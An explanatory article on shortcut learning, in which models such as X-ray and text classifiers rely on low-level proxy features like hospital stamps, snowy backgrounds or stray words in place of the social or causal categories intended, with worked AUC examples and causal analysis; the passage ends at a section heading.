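# Low-level proxy features standing in for social and causal categories in learned models

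## What it means for a feature to stand in for a category

A proxy feature is a property of the input that a model uses because it tends to accompany the category people want the model to recognise. A model for finding disease in chest X-rays may respond to the machine's exposure setting, and a model for rating the trustworthiness of a text may respond to a turn of phrase. Such models can do very well on data that resemble their training data and badly on other data, and an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish them from models that recognise the category itself.

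In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They hand-picked just 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) using features from an early layer of Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers had built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice.

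The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same images with explanations from LIME, their own method, which greys out patches of an image at random, records how the output shifts, and marks the patches that count most towards the prediction. After seeing these, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, and the students already knew what a misleading correlation was, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. Still, even with this training, more than half of the students did not mention the snow before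 they saw the explanations.

The *input* is the photograph, a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A *low-level feature* is a property that a program can compute directly from the input, in this case a light area along the bottom. ("Snow" is a human interpretation of that area; a pale floor might have had the same effect.) The *target* is the label the classifier learns to predict, "wolf" or "husky". The *high-level category* is what people want the label to track, in this case the kind of animal. In the 20 training images, the light area and the kind of animal coincided, so the feature could stand in for the category without causing any training errors.

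### Social and causal categories

Wolves are a fairly easy category to check, because someone who knows animals can recognize one by looking. *Social* categories, such as race, class or sexual orientation, are harder to check. So are *causal* categories, such as a disease or a mechanism that produces the observed effects. Neither kind appears directly in pixels or words, though the reasons differ.

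Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Unlike height, which a ruler measures with errors that usually average out over repeated measurements, this position can't be measured directly. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income, wealth, education and occupation, and every such inference relies on assumptions. Even measuring income requires them. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up claimants' wages over a rolling one-month window, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. A photograph or a paragraph of text is even less direct evidence of status. It may record clothes, a street or a spelling, but not the relation to other people that makes someone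 working class.

A disease, by contrast, exists in the body, but an image records only some of its effects. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, count disease status among *latent constructs*, which matter to a decision but do not appear in any column of the data. They note that the illness can help produce the data, including the patient's test results and medical history. A diagnostic model then has to infer a cause from its effects, and few effects have only one possible cause. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, points out that glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

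When a model predicts a disease, a better test or the later course of the illness can often show whether it was right, but better measurement does not help much with race or class if people disagree about what makes someone a member.

### Proxy targets and proxy features

A proxy can stand in for a category in a model's inputs or its outputs. The label a model predicts may not be what people wanted to predict, in which case it is a *proxy target*. For example, the US justice system uses a tool called COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Jacobs and Wallach observe that its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But arrests depend on where the police go as well as on what people do, and policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Similarly,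 health-care models have predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need.

A model can reproduce every label correctly and still predict the wrong thing, even when the labelling is careful. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives the example of skin-cancer tools that learn from biopsy results. Even if pathologists read every biopsy correctly, early cases among Black patients in the United States may be scarce in the data, because these patients are typically diagnosed at a later stage. The labels then partly reflect who had a timely biopsy, whereas a doctor wants to know what the diagnosis would be if the diagnostic process were equally reliable for everyone. Tal criticises what he calls the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model that reproduces every label counts as perfectly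 accurate.

At the input end, a model can rely on the wrong cue even when its labels are right. In the husky experiment, every photograph labelled as a wolf showed one, but the classifier based its decisions on the wrong property of the picture, a *proxy feature*. Relabelling the 20 photographs would not have helped; the training set needed photographs of wolves on grass. A wrong label and a wrong cue can also occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions about applicants, which are not the same as how well those people would have done the job. The model favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because it could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

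*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) separates two senses of the word "proxy". A postcode may correlate with race, and a credit model may use the postcode in place of race. A proxy feature has to both correlate with the category and be used in its place.

It is not obvious what makes snow the wrong cue. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 machine-learning papers in depth and found that researchers rarely use this definition. Instead, they object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, would not be used by a human, or does harm. One objection can apply where another does not. For example, a pattern too fine for any human to see might hold in every hospital,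 and a correlation that holds everywhere might still harm the people it concerns. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone and mostly reflects what the developer or user intended.

Intentions seem to determine whether a cue should be labeled "spurious", but only outside evidence can establish that the cue is connected to the disease or mechanism in question. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*.

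### Encoding, reliance and environments

Information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. *Encoding* means that information about a category can be recovered from the input or from the model's internal state. *Reliance* means that altering or removing that information would change the model's output. The husky photographs encoded the animal's colour and pose, but the classifier relied on the light background instead.

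Researchers often express encoding as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An example with five patients:

- Scores for the three patients with the disease: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4
- Scores for the two patients without it: 0.6, 0.2
- Pairs in which the patient with the disease scores higher: 5 of 6, so the AUC is about 0.83

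The one pair in the wrong order is 0.4 against 0.6.

Ceccon and colleagues measure how strongly a dataset encodes a protected trait, such as gender, by training a classifier to predict the trait from all the other features and reporting its AUC. They call any feature that correlates with the trait a proxy, whether or not a later model uses it, so the AUC doesn't measure a model's reliance on proxies. Researchers usually test what a model's internal state encodes by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on that state.

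How well a probe recovers an attribute from a model can differ greatly from how much the model relies on that attribute. In the chest X-ray models that Sharma audited, a probe recovers the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.99. To measure reliance, Sharma removed the directions in the models' features that carry age and sex, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. The AUC for disease fell by between 0.013 and 0.026. This drop does not prove a fault, because disease and ageing may alter the same part of an image, in which case removing the signal for age also removes some of the signal for disease.

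People also cannot count on seeing what a model encodes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally cannot find the features that would let them do the same.

Whether relying on a feature does harm depends on the *environment* where the model is used next. An environment is a source of data with its own correlations, such as one hospital, one website or one year. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, define it as a subset of the data with a distinct data-generating process.

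Ribeiro and colleagues report a case in which the misleading cues were already in the data. They trained a text classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. It was 94% accurate on unseen messages from the same collection. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which has no connection to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers then gathered 819 web pages on each subject from elsewhere, and the classifier's accuracy on these was only 57.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They trained a second classifier after deleting many such words by hand. It scored lower on the original collection (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the usual test score would have favored the classifier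 that did worse on the web pages.

### The tank story and the term "shortcut learning"

For decades, people have taught this problem with a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and it had learned to tell the weather apart. In other versions it learned the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects these versions, concludes that the episode probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, the number of photographs and the cue, and none can be traced to a report of the experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose 1992 article helped to establish the story, introduced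 it as a "legend". *Detecting Tanks* rules out a much-reused image collection as the origin because the 1992 version is too early. The story most likely began with a remark from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that, some fifty years before, after a talk in Los Angeles, he had suggested that the network on show had merely separated bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did publish work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, but Kanal remembered it as a success. The husky experiment has also begun to change in retelling, with a 2017 article presenting its deliberate flaw as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also doubts that such failures are common in practice, because people would otherwise cite real ones, though the newsgroup classifier is a real example, at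 least in the laboratory.

Geirhos and colleagues gave the problem its present name in 2020. They define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. Their simplest example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location, and its performance fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. No test set from the same source, however large, could have distinguished the three rules. Some rules fit the training data but fail on fresh data from the same source, whereas shortcuts fail when the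 source changes and the intended rule still works. The paper brought together separate lines of work on dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. The separate names remain in use, and six years later Delzer and Bender still found several research communities working on the same fault and citing mostly their own members.

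## Why the correlation exists in the data and when it breaks

A shortcut stops working when the correlation behind it breaks, and what can break a correlation depends on how it arose. Most of these correlations arise in one of five ways. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from cause to effect, as in smoking → lung cancer.

### Five routes into the data

A *common cause* produces both the feature and the category, although neither affects the other. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides:

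bright night ← phase of the moon → large tide

The correlation between brightness on the beach and the height of the sea breaks when someone changes the brightness directly, since floodlights would not raise the sea. It also breaks when something, such as a week of cloud, interferes with one of the causal links. In a similar case, hospital staff use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and pneumonia is common among these patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues warn in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that a model could learn to rate any portable scan as more likely to show pneumonia. That rule would fail in a hospital that used portable machines for everybody.

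*Selection into the dataset* can link two things that are unrelated outside it:

kind of animal → picture is in the dataset ← background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical image collection in which most cows appear in green pastures and most camels in deserts, because of how people gathered the pictures. Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated medical conditions. In a made-up population of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have pneumonia, 1,000 have a pacemaker and 100 have both, so a pacemaker makes pneumonia neither more nor less likely. A teaching archive keeps the X-rays of the 1,900 patients who have at least one of the two. The 900 patients in the archive without a pacemaker all have pneumonia, so a model trained on it can learn to treat a missing pacemaker as a perfect sign of pneumonia. That rule fails on patients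 who were not selected this way.

The *labelling or measuring process* can also tie a feature to a label:

look of the image ← hospital → labelling rule → label "pneumonia"

Zech and colleagues used software to read radiologists' reports from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and it labelled an image positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two hospital systems in their study were stricter. Under such rules, the look of a Mount Sinai image would correlate with the label even if the same share of patients were sick everywhere. Relabelling all the images under one rule would break this correlation. The timing of a measurement matters as well. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube:

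pneumothorax → treatment → chest tube in the picture

The disease leads to a tube only when a doctor decides to insert one. The correlation therefore breaks in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube.

A *social arrangement* can put different groups of people in different places, and the places leave traces in the data:

health ← where people live and work → clinic they attend → look of the image

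Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that could tell which clinical centre a knee X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed significantly between the centres, so a model could predict outcomes partly by recognising the centre. Race and insurance status in chest X-rays may be another case. The correlation comes from a common cause, but one that lasts only as long as a policy or a housing market does. It may hold for decades and then break within a month, when a clinic replaces its machines or an insurer sends its patients elsewhere.

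Finally, a correlation can arise by chance in a finite sample, with no arrows in the diagram. Suppose someone labels 20 images "sick" or "healthy" by tossing a coin. Any given yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 labels. A program that can compute a million independent features will find about one perfect match on average. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on language about AI in medicine, points out that image networks can find patterns even in datasets of random numbers. New data from the same source are enough to break a chance correlation. An ordinary held-out test set therefore reliably exposes this route but not the other four, which leave the same correlation in the test images.

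Data alone often can't show which causal diagram is right. *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* (Wang and Boddeti, 2022) notes that without strong assumptions, nobody can distinguish a direct cause from a hidden common cause. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) explains that when several variables are measured, some patterns of independence do rule out a hidden common cause. Its method marks the undecided links with a separate symbol.

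### A stamp at two hospitals

This made-up example shows how much a proxy feature can add to a test score without carrying any information about an individual patient. Hospital A stamps a mark on all 1,000 of its images, and 400 of its patients are sick. Hospital B stamps none of its 1,000 images, and 50 of its patients are sick. The stamp is realistic, since *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, a paper on finding shortcuts in medical imaging, gives a text label on the image as a typical misleading cue.

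A researcher pools the images and scores each one 1 if it has a stamp and 0 if it doesn't. The pool has 450 sick and 1,550 healthy patients, which makes 697,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient.

- Only the sick patient has a stamp: 400 × 950 = 380,000 pairs
- Only the healthy patient has a stamp: 50 × 600 = 30,000 pairs
- Both or neither have one: 287,500 pairs, which count as half

Across both hospitals, the AUC is (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or about 0.75. Within hospital A, every image has a stamp, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 within hospital B, where no image has a stamp. The stamp predicts disease in the pooled data only because it identifies the hospital, and the two hospitals have different rates of disease.

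Hospital C stamps every image, and 50 of its 1,000 patients are sick. The stamp again has an AUC of 0.5. A screening tool that flags stamped images would flag all 1,000 patients, 950 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate would rise from 39% in the pooled data to 100%. If the tool reported probabilities instead, it would give every patient a 40% chance of disease when the true rate is 5%.

Real models usually combine a proxy feature with genuine signs of disease, which makes the failure harder to notice. Suppose that at every hospital a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A model that uses both the stamp and the shadow will learn these rates from hospitals A and B:

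| Image | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp and shadow | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| Shadow only | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Stamp only | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| Neither | 10 | 855 | 1% |

On the pooled data this model has an AUC of about 0.92. Within any one hospital, including C, the AUC is 0.85, the same as for the shadow alone. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a researcher who checked nothing else at hospital C would miss that the model's probabilities there are badly wrong. The model gives patients with a shadow an 84% chance of disease when the true figure is 30%, and patients without one a 13% chance when the true figure is about 1%.

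### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

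They then trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. As in the stamp example, a good part of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

The other figures suggest that the network did not become worse at recognising pneumonia when its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815, although people often read the fall that way. It did at least as well in Indiana as within either of the hospitals it was trained on, and networks trained on only one of those hospitals scored lower in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756). The three Indiana scores are uncertain because there were only 39 positive cases, so it is safer to conclude only that 0.931 never measured how well the network recognised pneumonia.

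The researchers then tested whether the gap in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
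| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did on new images from those hospitals. The more their rates differed, the higher it scored on their images. Its scores in Indiana were lower in all four unequal conditions than in the equal one, which suggests that the shortcut also displaced some learning about lungs, or that the cues for the hospital varied from image to image in Indiana and distorted the ranking. The evidence for this drop is weaker because the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme split and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the equal split.

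The images contained many cues to the hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The network responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have achieved little.

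The heatmaps came from the network that identifies hospitals, so they show that the images encode the hospital. They don't show that the pneumonia model learned to detect the token, although Bell and Wang describe the finding that way. The evidence that the pneumonia model relies on hospital information comes from the experiment with unequal rates.

A single hospital can also contain more than one environment. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans made on the wards from those made in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for Mount Sinai alone could have used the machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

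### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

In the pneumonia study, real signs of disease were mixed with traces of the hospital. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024, *Scientific Reports*) removed the real signs by predicting whether patients avoid refried beans and whether they avoid beer, neither of which a knee X-ray could plausibly show. They used over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the US collection in which Koback and colleagues had identified the clinical centres, and trained ResNet18, a small standard image network. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

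Both figures are far from perfect but clearly better than guessing. ZME Science wrongly reports them as accuracy. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers deny both that the networks had found a hidden truth about diet in the knee and that the result was mere chance.

To find out what else the images contained, the researchers trained networks to predict possible confounders, variables that might connect the image with the diet. ZME Science reports an accuracy of 98.7% for the patient's sex, 98.2% for the clinical site and 92.1% for race. Networks could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year the image was taken. The figure for race is hard to interpret on its own, because always guessing the largest group can also give high accuracy if that group is large enough.

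These confounders could produce the correlation by different routes. Clinics in different regions may differ in both their equipment and their patients' eating habits, and that pairing would be a social arrangement. Sex could contribute through anatomy, because men's and women's knees differ in shape and size. If men and women in the study also differed in how often they drank beer, part of the 0.73 could have come from anatomy, and that part would persist after a clinic changed its machines.

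The researchers did not establish how much each confounder contributed. They caution that a network's ability to learn a variable does not mean that it uses it when learning something else. They also tried removing cues, which is a better test of reliance, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from their own institution, describes these attempts as only marginally successful. Hill says there that a model prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. When an image contains several cues for the same thing, removing one may hardly change the score, even if the model was using it.

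### When a pattern of pixels is a causal category

Stamps and shadows already have names. A model receives only pixels, and many different combinations of pixels might predict a target. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, worked out which of these combinations count as causes. They consider a target behaviour that follows an image, such as a person's response on seeing it, and sort all possible images in two ways:

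- Two images are in the same *observational class* if the behaviour is equally likely after either of them in ordinary data. In symbols, P(T | I) is the same, where T is the behaviour and I is the image.
- Two images are in the same *causal class* if the behaviour is equally likely when an experimenter puts either of them in place and leaves the rest of the world alone. The symbol for this is P(T | man(I)), with "man" short for manipulation.

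A barometer's reading predicts the weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so all readings belong to one causal class with respect to the weather. They may belong to several classes with respect to whether someone packs an umbrella, because people act on the reading they see.

The paper's main example uses images of bars. A hidden switch, which is on half the time, puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. A different switch puts in a horizontal bar, and the sight of that bar makes the behaviour more likely. With some illustrative probabilities:

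| Image | Behaviour in ordinary data | Behaviour when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

In ordinary data, a vertical bar means that the hidden switch is on. When an experimenter draws the bar, the switch is still on only half the time. The probability for any image with a horizontal bar is then the average of 0.6 and 0.9, and for any image without one, the average of 0.1 and 0.4. The four observational classes therefore merge into two causal classes. Chalupka and colleagues call the variable that distinguishes the causal classes, here the horizontal bar, the *visual cause*. They call the variable that distinguishes observational classes within a causal class, here the vertical bar, the *spurious correlate*.

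Their Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this. Under their assumptions, the causal classes are almost always a *coarsening* of the observational ones, meaning that each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes. A researcher can therefore run far fewer experiments, by learning the observational classes from ordinary data and testing one image from each. In the example, four tests would cover every possible arrangement of bars.

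Here, "almost always" means that the exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence, which has probability zero in the theorem. For example, if the vertical and horizontal bars each raised the probability by 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a probability of 0.5 in ordinary data. They would share an observational class despite having different effects. With limited data, a researcher cannot tell 0.50 from 0.51, so near-coincidences could still cause problems.

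Intervening on the image also tests what a model has learned. Chalupka and colleagues trained a network to make the smallest change to an image that would change the behaviour, then tested the altered images. At first, about 40% of the changes failed. The researchers added the results of each round to the training data, and after 20 rounds about 6% failed. By then the network was adding and removing horizontal bars and leaving vertical ones alone, although both kinds predicted the behaviour.

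The theorem does not apply directly to diagnosis. It assumes that the target comes after the image and causes nothing in it, but a disease comes first and causes the shadow. Editing an X-ray does not change the patient's disease, so all X-rays belong to a single causal class with respect to the disease, and neither the shadow nor the stamp is a cause of it. Only an intervention on the patient could distinguish the two. Treating the pneumonia, for example, should remove the shadow and leave the stamp. The theorem fits better when the target for the same X-rays is a radiologist's verdict, because the radiologist responds to the image.

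It is also hard to decide how fine the classes should be. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extends the method to effects that must also be assembled from many small measurements, such as pixels. But Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the method sometimes merges classes that people have practical reasons to keep apart, and separates others that they have reasons to merge. For example, two images that produce a behaviour with probabilities of 0.750 and 0.751 are in different causal classes, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. On this view, causal facts limit which categories make sense, but people's aims also help determine which are worth having.

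### The same relation in every environment

Experiments on patients or images are often impossible, but data from several environments can sometimes take their place. A set of features meets the *invariance criterion* if its relation to the target is the same in every environment. Formally, for any two environments e and f,

Pₑ(Y | X) = P_f(Y | X),

where Y is the target and X is the set of features. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, show that the complete set of a target's direct causes meets this criterion, provided that the environments differ only in ways that do not act on the target itself. An incomplete set of causes may fail it.

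A set of features can also meet the criterion without being the set of causes. If all the environments are identical, for instance, the criterion cannot rule out any set. Peters and colleagues therefore collect every set that passes and keep only the features that all of these sets share. This may leave no features if the data are not informative enough, but it keeps the risk of wrongly naming a feature as a cause below a chosen level.

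In the stamp example, whether the data can show that the stamp is an unreliable predictor depends on which environments are available. Comparing hospitals A and C shows it, since 40% of patients with stamped images are sick at A and 5% at C. Comparing A and B does not, because all of A's images are stamped and none of B's are, so a single rule of 40% sick with a stamp and 5% without fits both hospitals exactly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that methods for training invariant models generally need the accidental correlation to vary between the training environments. That variation had to be built into the paper's own text data deliberately.

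The shadow is a genuine sign of disease, but it does worse than the stamp here. Among patients with a shadow, 84% are sick at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, so the shadow fails the criterion. This happens because the hospitals differ in how many people are sick, and Peters and colleagues have to exclude changes in the target itself. At every hospital, however, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a shadow. For a disease and its signs, it is usually more sensible to check this relation, from disease to sign. Someone who applied the standard criterion to hospitals A and B without asking which way causation runs would keep the stamp and discard the shadow.

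Arjovsky and colleagues turned the criterion into a method that trains a network to describe the input so that the same classifier is best in every environment. For the cows and camels, this description would leave out the background. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which more than one invariant predictor exists and the method selects one that does worse in new environments. Invariance across the hospitals in a training set is evidence about the next hospital, but its strength depends on whether the next hospital differs from them in the same ways they differ from one another.

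### What "accidental" and "spurious" can mean

An accidental correlation depends on how one environment came about and may not hold in the next. A spurious correlation, in the statistician's sense, is one that isn't causal. The correlation between moonlight and tides is spurious but not accidental, because the moon drives both on every coast. The correlation between drought and poor harvests is causal, but it can disappear where farmers irrigate their fields.

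Bell and Wang found four objections to correlations in machine-learning papers: that they are irrelevant, fail on new data, aren't what a human would use, or do harm. These objections don't line up with the two properties, and each depends on something outside the data. Relevance depends on the task. In one of their examples, a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, the angler counts as irrelevant background only because the collection has a label for this kind of fish but none for anglers. Similarity to human judgment is a strange requirement for a diagnostic tool that is supposed to outperform doctors. A correlation can do harm even when it is true and widespread. Most nurses are women, but people may still object to an image generator that shows only women when someone asks for a nurse.

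Failure on new data is the objection closest to what "accidental" means, and it has to be judged against a specified range of environments. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold in every conceivable dataset, all correlations would be spurious, since one can always imagine a dataset where a given correlation fails. Calling the stamp accidental therefore makes sense only relative to the hospitals where someone might use the model. If hospitals A and B were the only two in the world and never changed, the stamp would reliably predict a patient's risk, although it would not help identify which patients within a hospital were sick.

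Using proxy features can be reasonable when the aim is only to predict, because a stable correlation may be good enough whether or not it is causal. For example, a person can forecast the tide fairly well by measuring the brightness of the night. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case with skin cancer. A model that uses only the causes of the disease is safe when symptoms look different in a new population, but it leaves out useful information. If one symptom happens to look the same in both populations, a model that includes it is also invariant and can predict better. The paper adds that ordinary training frequently beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks, partly because it isn't possible to tell from the available data which features are invariant, and partly because the invariant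 features can be weak predictors.

The reply depends on knowing that the correlation is stable where people will use the model. Kostin and colleagues studied how many labelled cases from the new place are needed to choose between candidate linear regression models. When one candidate is much better there than the others, a few cases are enough. When the difference is small compared with roughly 1/n, where n is the number of cases, no method can reliably pick the better one, even with unlimited data from the old place. Large failures therefore take relatively few labels to detect, provided that someone collects those labels at the new hospital before relying on the model.

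A stable correlation is also not enough if the feature appears too late to be useful. Zech and colleagues suggested that a model for pneumothorax might detect chest tubes, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, now lists these tubes among the documented cases. Doctors everywhere use them, so the correlation might hold in tests at many hospitals. But a patient with a tube already has a diagnosis, and the model would be most likely to miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

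## How training comes to prefer the low-level feature

To train a classifier, a program adjusts the model's parameters until the average error on the training examples is as small as possible. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, write this average as

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of examples, xᵢ for an input, yᵢ for its label, f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's output and ℓ for the loss, a penalty computed for each example. Classifiers mostly use the *log-loss*, or cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct label. The formula has no term for which property of the input led to the output. Training therefore gives weight to any feature that lowers the average loss, and a hospital's stamp counts as much as a shadow on the lung if it predicts the label as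 well.

### When the cue is the better predictor

Suppose that half of all cases are positive. A *core feature*, the one people want the model to use, agrees with the label 85% of the time. A cue agrees with it 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The best predictor then gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

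- Core feature: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73
- Cue: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

A feature that points to "positive" adds its weight to the score, and one that points to "negative" subtracts it. The cue's weight (2.94) is larger than the other feature's (1.73), so the cue determines the prediction whenever the two disagree.

| Which features are right | Share of training cases | Probability given to the correct label |
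|---|---|---|
| Both | 80.75% | 0.991 |
| Cue only | 14.25% | 0.770 |
| Core feature only | 4.25% | 0.230 |
| Neither | 0.75% | 0.009 |

The predictor is right in the first two rows, which make up 95% of cases. The cue alone would be just as accurate, because the core feature only changes how confident the predictor is. The average log-loss is 0.42 with the core feature alone, 0.20 with the cue alone and 0.14 with both.

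In a new environment, the cue agrees with the label only half the time. The predictor still follows it and gets 50% accuracy, while the core feature alone would get 85%. Its average log-loss rises to about 1.00. A model that gave every case a probability of 50% would do better, at 0.69, because it makes no confident errors.

A model relies on the low-level feature because the best predictor for its training data does so, not because it was poorly optimised. More data from the same source, longer training or a larger network would only bring the model closer to that predictor.

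Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no model can score above 75% from shape alone. In the training data, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on these data but 23.7% on test images where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

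### Simplicity bias

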